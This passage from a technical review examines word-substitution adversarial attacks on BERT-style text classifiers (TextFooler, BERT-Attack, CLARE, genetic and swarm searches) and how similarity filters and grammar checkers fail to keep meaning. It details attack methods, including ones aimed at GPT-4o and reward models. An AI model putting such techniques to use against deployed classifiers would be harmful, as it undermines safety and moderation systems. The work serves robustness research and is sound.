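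Li and colleagues compared CLARE with earlier attacks on BERT, using texts of up to 100 words. They also built a version of TextFooler that uses the language model GPT-2 to reject replacements that don't fit the context. The original AG News items had an average perplexity of 62.8.

| Attack | Success, Yelp | Success, AG News | Words changed, AG News | Perplexity, AG News | USE score, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
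| TextFooler | 77.0% | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331.3 | 0.69 |
| TextFooler with GPT-2 | 34.0% | 23.1% | 21.9% | 144.6 | 0.74 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.8% | 63.4% | 7.9% | 90.6 | 0.71 |
| CLARE | 79.7% | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.76 |

Masked language models produce more fluent text. The GPT-2 filter cuts TextFooler's success rate by more than half, which means that many of its successful attacks depend on words that don't suit the sentence. BERT-Attack's success rate on AG News is 63% here, whereas the accuracies in its own paper imply 89%. The lower rate comes with a higher similarity score (0.71 compared with 0.63), so the two groups probably used different settings.

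Li and colleagues also removed CLARE's constraints one at a time on AG News. Without the similarity threshold, success rose from 79.1% to 82.4% and the USE score fell from 0.76 to 0.70. Without the minimum probability that the masked language model had to assign to each new word, success rose to 95.7%, the USE score fell to 0.61 and perplexity nearly doubled. Requiring words to fit the context therefore restrained the attack more than the similarity threshold did, and also did more to keep the similarity score up.

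CLARE uses context to find replacements that no dictionary of synonyms could suggest. In one published example, an AG News item reports that Sprint is in talks with Qualcomm about a network "the chipmaker is building" to deliver live television. CLARE changed "the chipmaker" to "Qualcomm", which refers to the same company here. CLARE can also replace "cybersecurity", a word missing from TextFooler's vocabulary. But in the same Sprint item it changed "live television" to "cable television", which is a different service.

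Insertion can be just as risky, because one fluent added word can change what a sentence means. In an MNLI pair, the first sentence says that a woman eagerly said a magic word, "but nothing happened". The second says that she became frustrated when the spell didn't work, and the correct label is neutral. CLARE inserted "unexpected" into the first sentence, making it "but nothing unexpected happened", and BERT predicted contradiction. The new sentence suggests that the spell went as planned, so BERT's prediction is at least defensible.

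### Generative language models as a source of words

A chat model can take instructions, so an attack can ask it for synonyms instead of words that fit a gap. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGLM-Pro a sentence and asked for 15 synonyms of one word that would keep the sentence's meaning and grammar. Their attack, LLM-Attack, does not replace names or pronouns, and it sets limits on word and sentence similarity. Under these constraints, it succeeded on 25.5% of MR reviews, compared with 16.2% for BAE and 31.4% for TextFooler. On IMDB, the rates were 53.7% for LLM-Attack, 36.4% for BAE and 76.0% for TextFooler.

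The chat model's words passed the filters more often than BERT's, but counter-fitted neighbours still produced the most successes. TextFooler normally uses 50 candidates per word, which may explain part of its lead. With its original, looser settings, BAE had succeeded on 59.2% of the MR reviews. One of those successes changed "you'll be rewarded with some fine acting" to "some bad acting", despite the antonym filter that Garg and Ramakrishnan describe. LLM-Attack changed the same line to "you'll be advantaged with some fine acting", which keeps the praise but isn't idiomatic English.

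Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, have a language model rephrase whole passages. Their attack, TREPAT, compares each rephrasing with the original and splits the differences into small independent changes. For example, it obtained "rise of" → "surge in", "is resulting in" → "has caused" and "discontent" → "unease" from one sentence about food prices. It tries these changes in combination, always building on the five most promising versions of the text.

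With 50 queries per text, TREPAT changed BERT's answer for 39% of short passages in a propaganda detection task, and BERT-Attack did so for 35%. On news articles, which averaged 709 words, TREPAT's success rate was 18.5% and BERT-Attack's was 0%, because BERT-Attack uses up its queries ranking the words. In one sentence Przybyła and colleagues describe, BERT-Attack replaced "Guardian", the newspaper's name, with "forward", while TREPAT changed "verified facts" to "confirmed data". The linguists who compared the two attacks' texts mostly preferred TREPAT's for keeping the meaning.

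Attacks that simply ask a language model for synonyms do little against large models used as classifiers. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes one, which tells a model to substitute synonyms while keeping the meaning and repeats the request up to twenty times. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested a related method in *From Insight to Exploit* that also uses typos and paraphrases. It fooled GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B in at most about 1% of cases.

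### Masked language models in the attacks of 2026

Attacks still use masked language models because the text they produce is readable. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares these attacks with gradient-guided ones, which tend to produce nonsensical text. Attacks that take replacements from a masked language model produce much more readable text and still succeed, including against retrievers, which find documents for a search, and reward models, which score other language models' answers.

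Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, trained the masked language model itself to attack. They kept most of BERT fixed and adjusted about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters, rewarding replacements by this formula:

r = α × (drop in the probability of the correct class) + (1 − α) × (USE similarity)

The trained attacker cut a BERT classifier's accuracy to 2.0% on SNLI and to 0.9% and 0.8% on the two test sets of MNLI, using 13 to 16 queries on average. Most of that drop doesn't depend on the training, since the untrained attacker already cut accuracy to 5.7%, 3.0% and 2.1%.

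For these tasks, Chen and colleagues set α to 1, which removes similarity from the reward. They also acknowledge that the attack has no explicit constraint on grammar. In their example, the attacker replaced the full stop after "among those people" with the letter "g", and BERT's prediction for "among those peopleg" changed from entailment to neutral. A reader would take this for a typing error and understand the sentence as before, so the correct label doesn't change. But "peopleg" fits no context, even though the masked language model was used to find replacements that fit.

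*HQA-VLAttack* (2026), an attack on models that link images with text, returns to choosing replacements with counter-fitted vectors. Its stated reason is the earlier objection that masked language models rely solely on context, so their predictions can differ in meaning from the original word. It uses BERT-Attack's method only for words that have no counter-fitted vector.

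## Experiments that tighten the constraints or swap the search method

New attacks often change the search method and the constraints together, so either could explain a higher success rate. Yoo and colleagues point out that Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with the 2018 genetic attack, even though the genetic attack has no USE check and instead uses a language model to reject words that don't fit the context. Yoo and colleagues also mention a 2019 attack whose inventors claimed to beat the genetic attack without any constraint on meaning. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to change either the search or the constraints and keep the other fixed.

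### TextFooler without its sentence check

Jin and colleagues ran one such experiment on their own attack. They removed the sentence similarity check, kept the rest, and attacked BERT again.

| Dataset | Accuracy after attack, with check | Accuracy after attack, without | USE score, with check | USE score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% | 6.2% | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| IMDB | 13.6% | 11.2% | 0.86 | 0.82 |
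| SNLI | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| MNLI | 9.6% | 7.9% | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Without the check, the success rate on MR rises from 86.6% to 92.8%. The attack also changes fewer words (14.8% instead of 16.7%), but the similarity score falls, so the individual replacements must be worse. In one example, the original text calls animated faces "expressive", which the attack changes to "affective" with the check and "diction" without it. The check removes some of the oddest words but does little to limit the attack.

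Hauser and colleagues found the same on AG News, where TextFooler succeeded on 85.0% of the items with the check and 88.8% without it. They attribute this to the drift that comes from comparing each new version with the previous one. When they kept both of TextFooler's thresholds but compared every version with the original text, the success rate fell to 25.0%. The table shows this result and the results when they also changed the thresholds. Their Yelp reviews all have fewer than 80 words.

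| Minimum word similarity | Minimum USE similarity | Compared with | Success, AG News | Success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | Previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | Original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | Original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | Original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Changing the reference text while keeping both thresholds the same causes the largest drop. Most of TextFooler's successes on AG News therefore depend on this implementation detail, which few readers of a results table would ask about.

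### Thresholds set from human judgement

Hauser and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand. Morris and colleagues had earlier tried to derive thresholds from human judgments. They first showed raters pairs of original and altered texts and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of the genetic attack 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues propose as the minimum for a meaning-preserving text. In one successful attack, TextFooler changed the description of a film from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction switched from positive to negative, which is arguably correct for the altered text.

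LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many of these are errors that people rarely make. For example, it found the wrong verb form after words like "can't", as in "can't compares", 25 times in the originals and 328 times in the 3,115 altered texts.

In the test of suspicion, raters saw real MR sentences mixed with TextFooler's versions and judged which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but they still mistook an altered sentence for a real one in 430 of 1,000 judgements.

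Morris and colleagues then looked for word and sentence thresholds. They asked raters whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, compared the answers with the cosine similarity of the words' counter-fitted vectors, and settled on a minimum of 0.9. This allows an angle of up to 26 degrees between the vectors, compared with 60 degrees for TextFooler's minimum of 0.5. With that threshold fixed, they generated texts at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 texts at each. The average rating reached "agree" at 0.98.

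The 0.98 is a cosine from a BERT sentence encoder fine-tuned to score similarity, not from USE. Two encoders can give the same pair of texts quite different scores, so 0.98 can't be compared with the USE thresholds of TextFooler or BAE.

TFAdjusted combines TextFooler's search with these two thresholds and LanguageTool. The table compares the two attacks on BERT.

| Measure | Attack | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
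|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1 to 5) | TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | | |
| | TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | | |
| Texts with new grammar errors | TextFooler | 52.8% | 61.2% | 28.3% | 26.7% | 20.1% |
| | TFAdjusted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success rate | TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| | TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

TFAdjusted's success rate is 71 to 88 percentage points lower than TextFooler's. Raters also found its MR sentences harder to spot, guessing correctly 58.8% of the time. The zeros for grammar follow from TFAdjusted's design and don't rule out errors that LanguageTool misses. TextFooler's rates for the three review datasets are calculated from the accuracies Jin and colleagues reported, so the two attacks may not have been run on exactly the same BERT models. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler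 on MR themselves, it succeeded 91.1% of the time, which makes the drop slightly larger.

They print the results of both attacks on ten randomly chosen MR reviews. In eight of them, TextFooler succeeds and TFAdjusted fails. In one of these eight, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which a good filter should reject. In another review, where both attacks succeeded, TextFooler changed "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", while TFAdjusted changed it to "clever traits". But the filters also block a fairer test of BERT. TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which flipped BERT's prediction from 99% negative to 87% positive, and TFAdjusted found no successful substitution for that review.

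To see which constraint does the work, Morris and colleagues removed one at a time.

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

(The paper's two tables give slightly different results for MNLI.) Without the word threshold, success on Yelp rises back to 74.6%, even though every altered text must still reach 0.98 on the sentence encoder and pass the grammar check. On IMDB, the attack then does slightly better than the original TextFooler. So even a sentence threshold that sounds strict lets most attacks through if nothing limits the individual words. The grammar check barely lowers the attack's success rate, presumably because replacements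 this close to the original word seldom cause grammatical errors that LanguageTool can detect.

### The same word filter for other attacks

Hauser and colleagues also added TextFooler's minimum word similarity of 0.5 to PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE, which have no such limit, and left the rest of each attack unchanged.

| Attack | AG News, original | AG News, with filter | Yelp, original | Yelp, with filter |
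|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 20.7% | 93.5% | 49.5% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 16.4% | 92.2% | 33.3% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 0.3% | 31.5% | 0.4% |

A minimum of 0.5 is lenient, since TextFooler's average rating was only 3.28 at that value. Yet imposing it eliminates nearly three quarters of BERT-Attack's successes on AG News.

The comparison favours TextFooler, which draws its candidates from the same vectors that the filter uses. The other attacks can use only those of their candidates that are also close to the original word in those vectors. For BAE, a word must be among the masked language model's 50 guesses, pass the word filter and keep the USE similarity above 0.936, and hardly any word meets all three conditions. The filter would probably also reject good replacements that depend on context, such as "Qualcomm" for "the chipmaker". So the fall to 0.3% is due more to BAE having few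 candidates left than to BERT being robust.

### Genetic and particle swarm search

Unlike TextFooler and BERT-Attack, two other attacks develop many altered texts side by side and combine them.

The attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) is modelled on natural selection. It first makes 60 copies of the text, each with one word replaced. For each replacement, it picks a word at random, favouring words with many near neighbours, and finds its eight nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors. It keeps the four that a language model ranks as most plausible in context, then inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong class, and uses that probability as the copy's fitness.

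If no copy fools the model, the attack creates a new generation by keeping the fittest copy and filling the other 59 places with children. Each child has two parents, chosen with probabilities proportional to their fitness, and takes each word from one parent or the other at random. The attack then makes one more replacement in the child. Suppose one parent reads "The plot is slim but charming" and the other "The plot is thin but quaint". Before that extra replacement, a child may read "The plot is slim but quaint", which combines both changes, or "The plot is thin but charming", which drops both. The attack can therefore undo an early replacement that turned out to be useless, which TextFooler can't do. If no copy fools the model within 20 generations, the attack stops.

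The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues fooled an LSTM on 97% of IMDB reviews, changing 14.7% of the words. They also tested the replacement step without breeding, applying it repeatedly to a single text, which succeeded on only 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words. Both methods had the same constraints, so the gain is due to the search, though a baseline that picks words at random is easier to beat than one that ranks them.

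Zang and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, a method modelled on flocks of birds. It also keeps 60 altered texts, called particles, each of which starts with one random replacement. The program records the best version of each particle so far and the best text in the whole swarm, where "best" again means the highest probability for the wrong class. Every word in a particle has a velocity v, which the program updates in each round:

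v ← ω × v + (1 − ω) × [I(p, x) + I(g, x)]

Here x is the current word, p the word at the same position in the particle's own best version, and g the word there in the swarm's best text. I is 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over 20 rounds. When a particle moves towards one of the best texts, it copies each word from that text with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ). If v is 0.5, ω is 0.8 and the word differs from both p and g, the new velocity is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0, which gives a probability of 50%. (Read literally, the formula lowers the chance of copying exactly those words that differ from both best texts. That looks like the wrong way round, but the search does well all the same.)

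Early on, particles mostly move towards their own best versions, which spreads the search out. Later they mostly move towards the swarm's best text. After moving, a particle may also have a word replaced at random, with a probability that falls to zero once half its words have changed.

Zang and colleagues changed the candidate words as well as the search method, but they tested the two changes separately. Their candidates come from HowNet, a dictionary that describes each sense of a word with a few of about 2,000 basic units of meaning. Two words can replace each other if a sense of one has the same units as a sense of the other. The table shows success rates against BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that average 17 words. The greedy search is the one from PWWS.

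| Candidates | Greedy | Genetic | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours, filtered by a language model | 56.2% | 66.2% | 74.4% |
| WordNet synonyms | 64.6% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| HowNet | 74.8% | | 91.2% |

The cell for genetic search with HowNet is empty because the published figures repeat another row exactly, apparently by mistake. Compared with greedy search using counter-fitted neighbours, changing the search method alone to particle swarm adds 18 points, and changing the word source alone to HowNet adds 19. HowNet offers 11 candidates per word on this dataset, while the other sources offer about three. Some of the extra words are only loosely synonymous with the original. The list for "pie" includes "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham", though Zang and colleagues consider many of its words appropriate.

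### Search methods under equal constraints

Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler with the genetic attack by running both searches under the same constraints, against the same BERT classifier, on 1,000 MR sentences.

| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
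| TFAdjusted's | TextFooler's | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search does better than TextFooler's search under both the loose and the strict constraints, the opposite of what Jin and colleagues' comparison had suggested. TextFooler's published lead came from its looser constraints. But the genetic search's advantage is small. Under the strict constraints, it raises the success rate by 1.4 points, or about a dozen sentences, and uses about 160 times as many queries. Tightening the constraints lowers the success rate of either search by more than 80 points.

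The search made a much larger difference in Zang and colleagues' table. Their greedy baseline was the PWWS search, which fixes its substitutes in advance and may simply be a weaker baseline than TextFooler. Yoo and colleagues ran the same searches with three candidate sources and found that the number of options also matters. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 throughout. For counter-fitted neighbours they measured it both on words and with BERTScore, for HowNet with BERTScore alone, and for WordNet with USE. The table gives the success rate against BERT on 500 MR sentences, with the average number of queries in brackets. Greedy search here tries every replacement at every position before each change, and beam search does the same but keeps the eight best texts each time instead of one.

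| Search | Counter-fitted | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 17.6% (12) | 48.8% (49) | 53.4% (24) |
| Words ranked by deletion | 17.0% (29) | 53.6% (59) | 54.0% (40) |
| Greedy | 20.6% (35) | 78.6% (214) | 59.4% (69) |
| Beam search | 21.8% (175) | 81.2% (632) | 65.8% (303) |
| Genetic | 21.8% (516) | 80.0% (1,670) | 65.6% (1,063) |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% (2,413) | 82.4% (2,039) | 65.4% (2,078) |

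The best and worst searches are five points apart with counter-fitted neighbours and 34 points apart with HowNet. In every row, the choice of candidates and filters changes the success rate by more than 30 points.

TextFooler's ranking does no better than random order here, except with HowNet. Yoo and colleagues let the random version continue to the end of the sentence, whereas Jin and colleagues had capped its changes in their ablation. Ranking does help on the long Yelp reviews, because its query count grows linearly with text length, while that of greedy and beam search grows quadratically. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking for long texts and beam search for short ones. In their comparison, beam search usually does at least as well as the genetic algorithm with fewer queries.

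Tight query budgets hurt population-based searches most. *TextHacker* (2022), which introduced an attack with hard-label access, explains why. With a population of 30, each round of a genetic or particle swarm search uses so many queries that the search seldom gets far enough to succeed. With a population of four, the search explores too little and changes too many words.

In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) removed most of the search. Their simplest attack goes through the words in random order, tries one random neighbour for each, and keeps it if it helps the attack. A second version makes repeated passes until the label changes or it reaches a query limit. They compared both versions with Yoo and colleagues' methods on MR, with minimum word similarity and BERTScore both at 0.9, both at 0.7, and without constraints.

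| Search | Minimum 0.9 | Minimum 0.7 | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neighbour, one pass | 11.5% | 33.6% | 68.3% |
| Random neighbour, repeated passes | 17.3% | 63.9% | 98.7% |
| Words ranked by deletion | 17.0% | 78.8% | 99.8% |
| Beam search | 21.8% | 90.2% | 100% |

At a similarity threshold of 0.9, random choice with repeated passes matches the ranking method with half as many queries. At 0.7, the ranking method beats it by 15 points and beam search beats it by 26. Without constraints, nearly every search method succeeds, so a success rate close to 100% there is little evidence that a new one is better.

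Despite these results, some new attacks still change the search method and the constraints together. Singh and colleagues' 2026 genetic attack cut BERT's accuracy on MR to 19.5%, compared with 36.5% for BAE and 59.8% for A2T. They attribute this to the genetic algorithm's ability to explore. But unlike BAE and A2T, their attack sets no limit on similarity or part of speech, and it changed 20.7% of the words, compared with 13.7% for BAE and 12.0% for A2T. In one review it replaced "dramatic" with "whopping", and it several times replaced "the" with "per". Without a run of the same search under BAE's constraints, we can't tell how much of the gain is due to the algorithm. Singh and colleagues recommend the attack mainly for stress tests in which fidelity to the original text matters less.

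### The price of success in meaning and fluency

To isolate the effect of similarity, Berger and colleagues also ran two attacks that involve no choice among replacements. One always inserts a word's nearest permitted neighbour, and the other always inserts the farthest. On SNLI with a minimum similarity of 0.7, the nearest neighbour succeeded in 32.0% of cases and the farthest in 57.2%. Without constraints, the rates were 58.0% and 81.0%. The replacements least like the original words thus fool BERT most often, so any search that maximises success will tend to select them. Hauser and colleagues noticed that all four attacks they studied also favoured replacements with low similarity.

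Some of the additional successes are not real errors by the model, because the attack also changed the text's correct label. Zang and colleagues loosened the constraints of the genetic attack on SST-2 and asked people to classify samples of the altered texts from before and after the loosening. Multiplying the success rate by the share of texts that kept their original label gives a rough estimate of how often the attack fooled the model without changing the correct answer.

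| Target model | Constraints | Success rate | Label-preserving | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original | 66.2% | 74.5% | 49% |
| BERT | Loosened | 83.5% | 56.5% | 47% |
| LSTM | Original | 67.7% | 65.5% | 44% |
| LSTM | Loosened | 90.3% | 59.5% | 54% |

Loosening the constraints raised the success rate against BERT by 17 points but produced no more real errors. Against the LSTM, fewer than half of the additional successes were real errors. The estimates of real errors are approximate because the samples contained only 200 texts and people gave the unaltered sentences the official label only 90% of the time.

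Enforcing fluency also lowers success rates. Li and colleagues' GPT-2 filter cut TextFooler's by more than half. A better search, however, can improve both success and fluency. It can change fewer words, which leaves fewer places where the text can go wrong. On Yelp reviews that every method attacked successfully, Yoo and colleagues' beam search changed 3.2% of the words and raised perplexity by 20%, while ranking by unknown-word replacement changed 6.5% and raised it by 44%.

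Restricting the comparison to reviews that every method flipped matters because a weak attack succeeds mainly on texts where one small change is enough, which makes its output look better than a strong attack's. *LBA* (2026), which presents an attack for small query budgets, addresses this problem by excluding methods from its quality comparison if their success rates are more than 20% below the others'.

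### Low success under strict filters

Morris and colleagues conclude from TFAdjusted's results that models are relatively robust to synonym substitution once the changes have to preserve meaning and grammar. Berger and colleagues call the models very brittle on the basis of similar success rates. They counted how many replacements a minimum word similarity of 0.9 allows. The 65,713 words in the counter-fitted vocabulary have 0.72 permitted neighbours on average. The average is 2.63 among words that have any, so nearly three quarters of the vocabulary can't be replaced. The limits on BERTScore and part of speech reduce the choice further.

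If three words in a sentence have three permitted replacements each, an attack can produce only 4³ − 1 = 63 altered texts, compared with the 10³⁴ or so that are possible with 50 candidates for each of 20 words. TFAdjusted's query count also suggests a small search space. With TextFooler's search, it used 27 queries per MR sentence, about 20 of them to rank the words, so it tested perhaps seven replacements before it succeeded or stopped. Seven attempts are a weak test of a classifier's robustness, and the attack succeeded against BERT in about one case in ten.

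The success rate among texts that offer a reasonable number of permitted changes would decide between the two readings. The published rates count an attack as failed whether BERT classified fifty good paraphrases of a sentence correctly or the attack had no replacement to try.

Strict thresholds also discard some fair tests, such as the "presentable date film". Hauser and colleagues object to thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 because the people they surveyed accepted some replacements that score lower. They still agree with Morris and colleagues that BERT is much more robust than the attack papers suggest. That conclusion is well supported as a correction to success rates of 80% or 90%, most of which depend on replacements that the stricter rules exclude. It doesn't extend to rewording in general, because all of these experiments allow only one-for-one word replacements.

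Attacks that rewrite the text can change far more of it than word-level attacks can. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026) compares such a method with BERT-Attack on three datasets, and the rewritten texts fool the classifier much more often and are more fluent. Their BERTScore is slightly lower, which the paper attributes to the measure favouring texts that keep most words in place. Stricter similarity limits don't necessarily stop this kind of attack. When Sultana and colleagues had language models write the adversarial texts and raised the minimum similarity score from 5 to 7, the success rate against GPT-4o rose slightly on both spam messages and hate speech.

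## Tests of the similarity measures themselves

Raising a similarity threshold improves an attack's texts only if the measure scores good replacements higher than bad ones. Chiang and Lee tested this for three kinds of filter: counter-fitted word vectors, a sentence encoder and the grammar checker LanguageTool. These filters matter a lot because the candidate sets contain few synonyms in the right sense. Even in PWWS, which draws on WordNet, only about a fifth of the replacements were such synonyms (20.2% by Chiang and Lee's main count and 16.2% by another in their appendix).

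### Word vectors and inflected forms

Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had replaced in a set of AG News items. They computed the cosine between each word's counter-fitted vector and the vectors of its right-sense synonyms, wrong-sense synonyms, antonyms, other forms of the same word, and random words. They then treated a minimum cosine as a detector that accepts every word scoring above that minimum and should ideally accept only right-sense synonyms.

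Precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that the detector accepts. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision over all levels of recall, so it doesn't depend on one threshold. The area is 1 for a perfect detector, and for a detector that guesses it equals the share of right-sense synonyms among the tested words. Chiang and Lee use a baseline of 0.5, which is the area for guessing if half of the tested words are right-sense synonyms.

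| Words to tell apart from right-sense synonyms | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random frequent words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in the wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The vectors separate antonyms almost perfectly, as expected, because counter-fitting pushes antonyms apart. They score only 0.627, little better than chance, at distinguishing the right sense of a word from the wrong one, because each word has one vector for all its senses. The true score may be somewhat higher, since a program assigned the senses and its errors would shrink the measured difference.

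An area below 0.5 means that other forms of a word, such as "recommends" or "recommendation", tend to score higher than its synonyms. A stricter threshold then lowers the share of synonyms among the accepted words. In an invented example, three synonyms of a word have cosines of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50, and three of its other forms have 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.65 accepts two synonyms and two other forms, 0.75 accepts one synonym and two other forms, and 0.85 accepts only two other forms. As the threshold falls and the detector accepts the first, second and third synonym, its precision is 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2, so the area is about 0.44, close to the measured value.

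TFAdjusted, which raised the minimum cosine from 0.5 to 0.9, shows the effect in practice. The table sorts the replacements each attack made in AG News items to fool BERT.

| Kind of replacement | TextFooler | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, right sense | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| Synonyms, wrong sense | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Other forms of the word | 5.0% | 43.2% |
| Everything else | 90.9% | 42.9% |

The stricter thresholds removed many unrelated words, but most of the remaining substitutions changed a word's form. In one item, TFAdjusted changed "Chavez Recall Vote" to "Chavez Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed". A reader would still understand the item and put it in the same class, so BERT's new answer is a real mistake. But it shows that BERT is sensitive to bad grammar, which a synonym attack is not meant to test.

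These figures again depend on WordNet, which misses good replacements such as "great" for "good". It can also allow bad ones, since a synonym with the right sense may not fit the words around it. Chiang and Lee studied only English, but they expect attacks built from the same components to have the same problems in other languages.

### Sentence encoders and shared words

Chiang and Lee next tested the Universal Sentence Encoder. In each news item, they replaced between one and ten of the words TextFooler had changed with words of a single kind, such as antonyms. They then compared the result with the original, using TextFooler's 15-word window.

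Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and wrong-sense synonyms scored as high as right-sense ones. Other forms of the original word scored highest. Random frequent words kept the similarity at roughly 0.80 or more. A high threshold can reject some of these random words, but no threshold can separate antonyms from synonyms if both get the same scores. Individual scores varied widely around these averages, and the distributions for the different kinds of replacement overlapped heavily. When Chiang and Lee encoded the whole text instead of the window, all the scores were higher.

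A simplified encoder shows why shared words have this effect. Suppose it just adds up the word vectors, and that these all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If an attack replaces n of m words with unrelated ones, the two sums still share m − n vectors, so

cos = (m − n) / m

If an encoder only adds up word vectors, replacing one word in a 15-word window gives a similarity score of 14/15, or 0.93, which passes TextFooler's limit of 0.878 whatever the new word means. In a full 39-word news item, the score is 0.97. If the new word's vector has a cosine of 0.7 with the old one's, the score for the window rises to 14.7/15, or 0.98. With ordinary word vectors, an antonym can easily have a cosine of 0.7, and the encoder then gives it the same score as a synonym with that cosine. Real encoders do more than add up vectors, but their scores in this test follow the same pattern.

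The benchmarks that made these encoders look reliable contain few pairs of sentences that differ by only a word. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) measured the word overlap between paired sentences on a scale from 0 to 100 in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*. The overlap averages 56 in a standard benchmark of rated sentence pairs and 93 in their own set of one-word changes and negations. An encoder can therefore agree well with human ratings on the benchmark but be a poor filter for word-level attacks.

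Chiang and Lee also tried four other encoders. Two strong general-purpose ones behaved much like USE. Two small models fine-tuned only on human similarity ratings separated antonyms from synonyms better, though at least one of them still couldn't distinguish right word senses from wrong ones. A2T uses that model, which its distributors have since marked as outdated because its vectors are low quality. An encoder with a better reputation may therefore filter substitutions less well.

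### A grammar checker that misses verb forms

To test LanguageTool, Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG News items in which it found no errors and changed the form of the verbs. They turned "servers bruise" into "servers bruises", for instance, and "IBM to hire" into "IBM to hires". They changed 4.37 verbs per item on average, and LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors. Even if every report was about one of the altered verbs, it missed more than three quarters of them. (A few of the changes are acceptable in British English, such as "company miss analysts' expectations", but far too few to explain the gap.)

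This undermines the 0% of new grammar errors that Morris and colleagues reported for TFAdjusted. Its word threshold favours other forms of the original word, and its grammar checker, LanguageTool, accepts many of them. An attack keeps trying replacements until one passes, so it tends to find errors the checker misses. Chiang and Lee conclude that TFAdjusted exposes a weakness in LanguageTool as well as in the classifier.

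### Attacking the encoder with antonyms

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, a 2020 paper by John Morris, attacks the similarity measure. The attack replaces words with their WordNet antonyms and succeeds if the similarity score stays above the threshold. In one example, it changes "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", with a USE similarity of 0.93. The premise describes two bearded men sitting side by side, so the entailment model is right to change its answer from entailment to contradiction. An ordinary attack would still count this as a model error. Morris calls such a text a second-order adversarial example because it fools the similarity measure, not the classifier.

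Morris ran this attack at many thresholds, requiring at least three antonyms per text, and ran an ordinary attack with WordNet synonyms at the same thresholds. As the threshold loosens, a good measure should accept many synonym texts before it accepts antonym texts. Morris plotted the two attacks' success rates against each other and scored each measure by the area under the curve, scaled so that 1 is the best possible value. Against BERT on SNLI, USE scored 0.730 and BERTScore, which compares individual tokens, scored 0.590. USE scored higher in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, but only by 0.383 to 0.382 on MR with BERT.

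At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris takes this as a sign that most published adversarial examples are real errors by the classifier. That inference is weak because the antonym attack had the harder task. It had to replace three words, and fewer words have antonyms in WordNet than have synonyms. The synonym attack also pooled synonyms from all senses of a word, as PWWS does, so many of its successes may have changed the meaning too.

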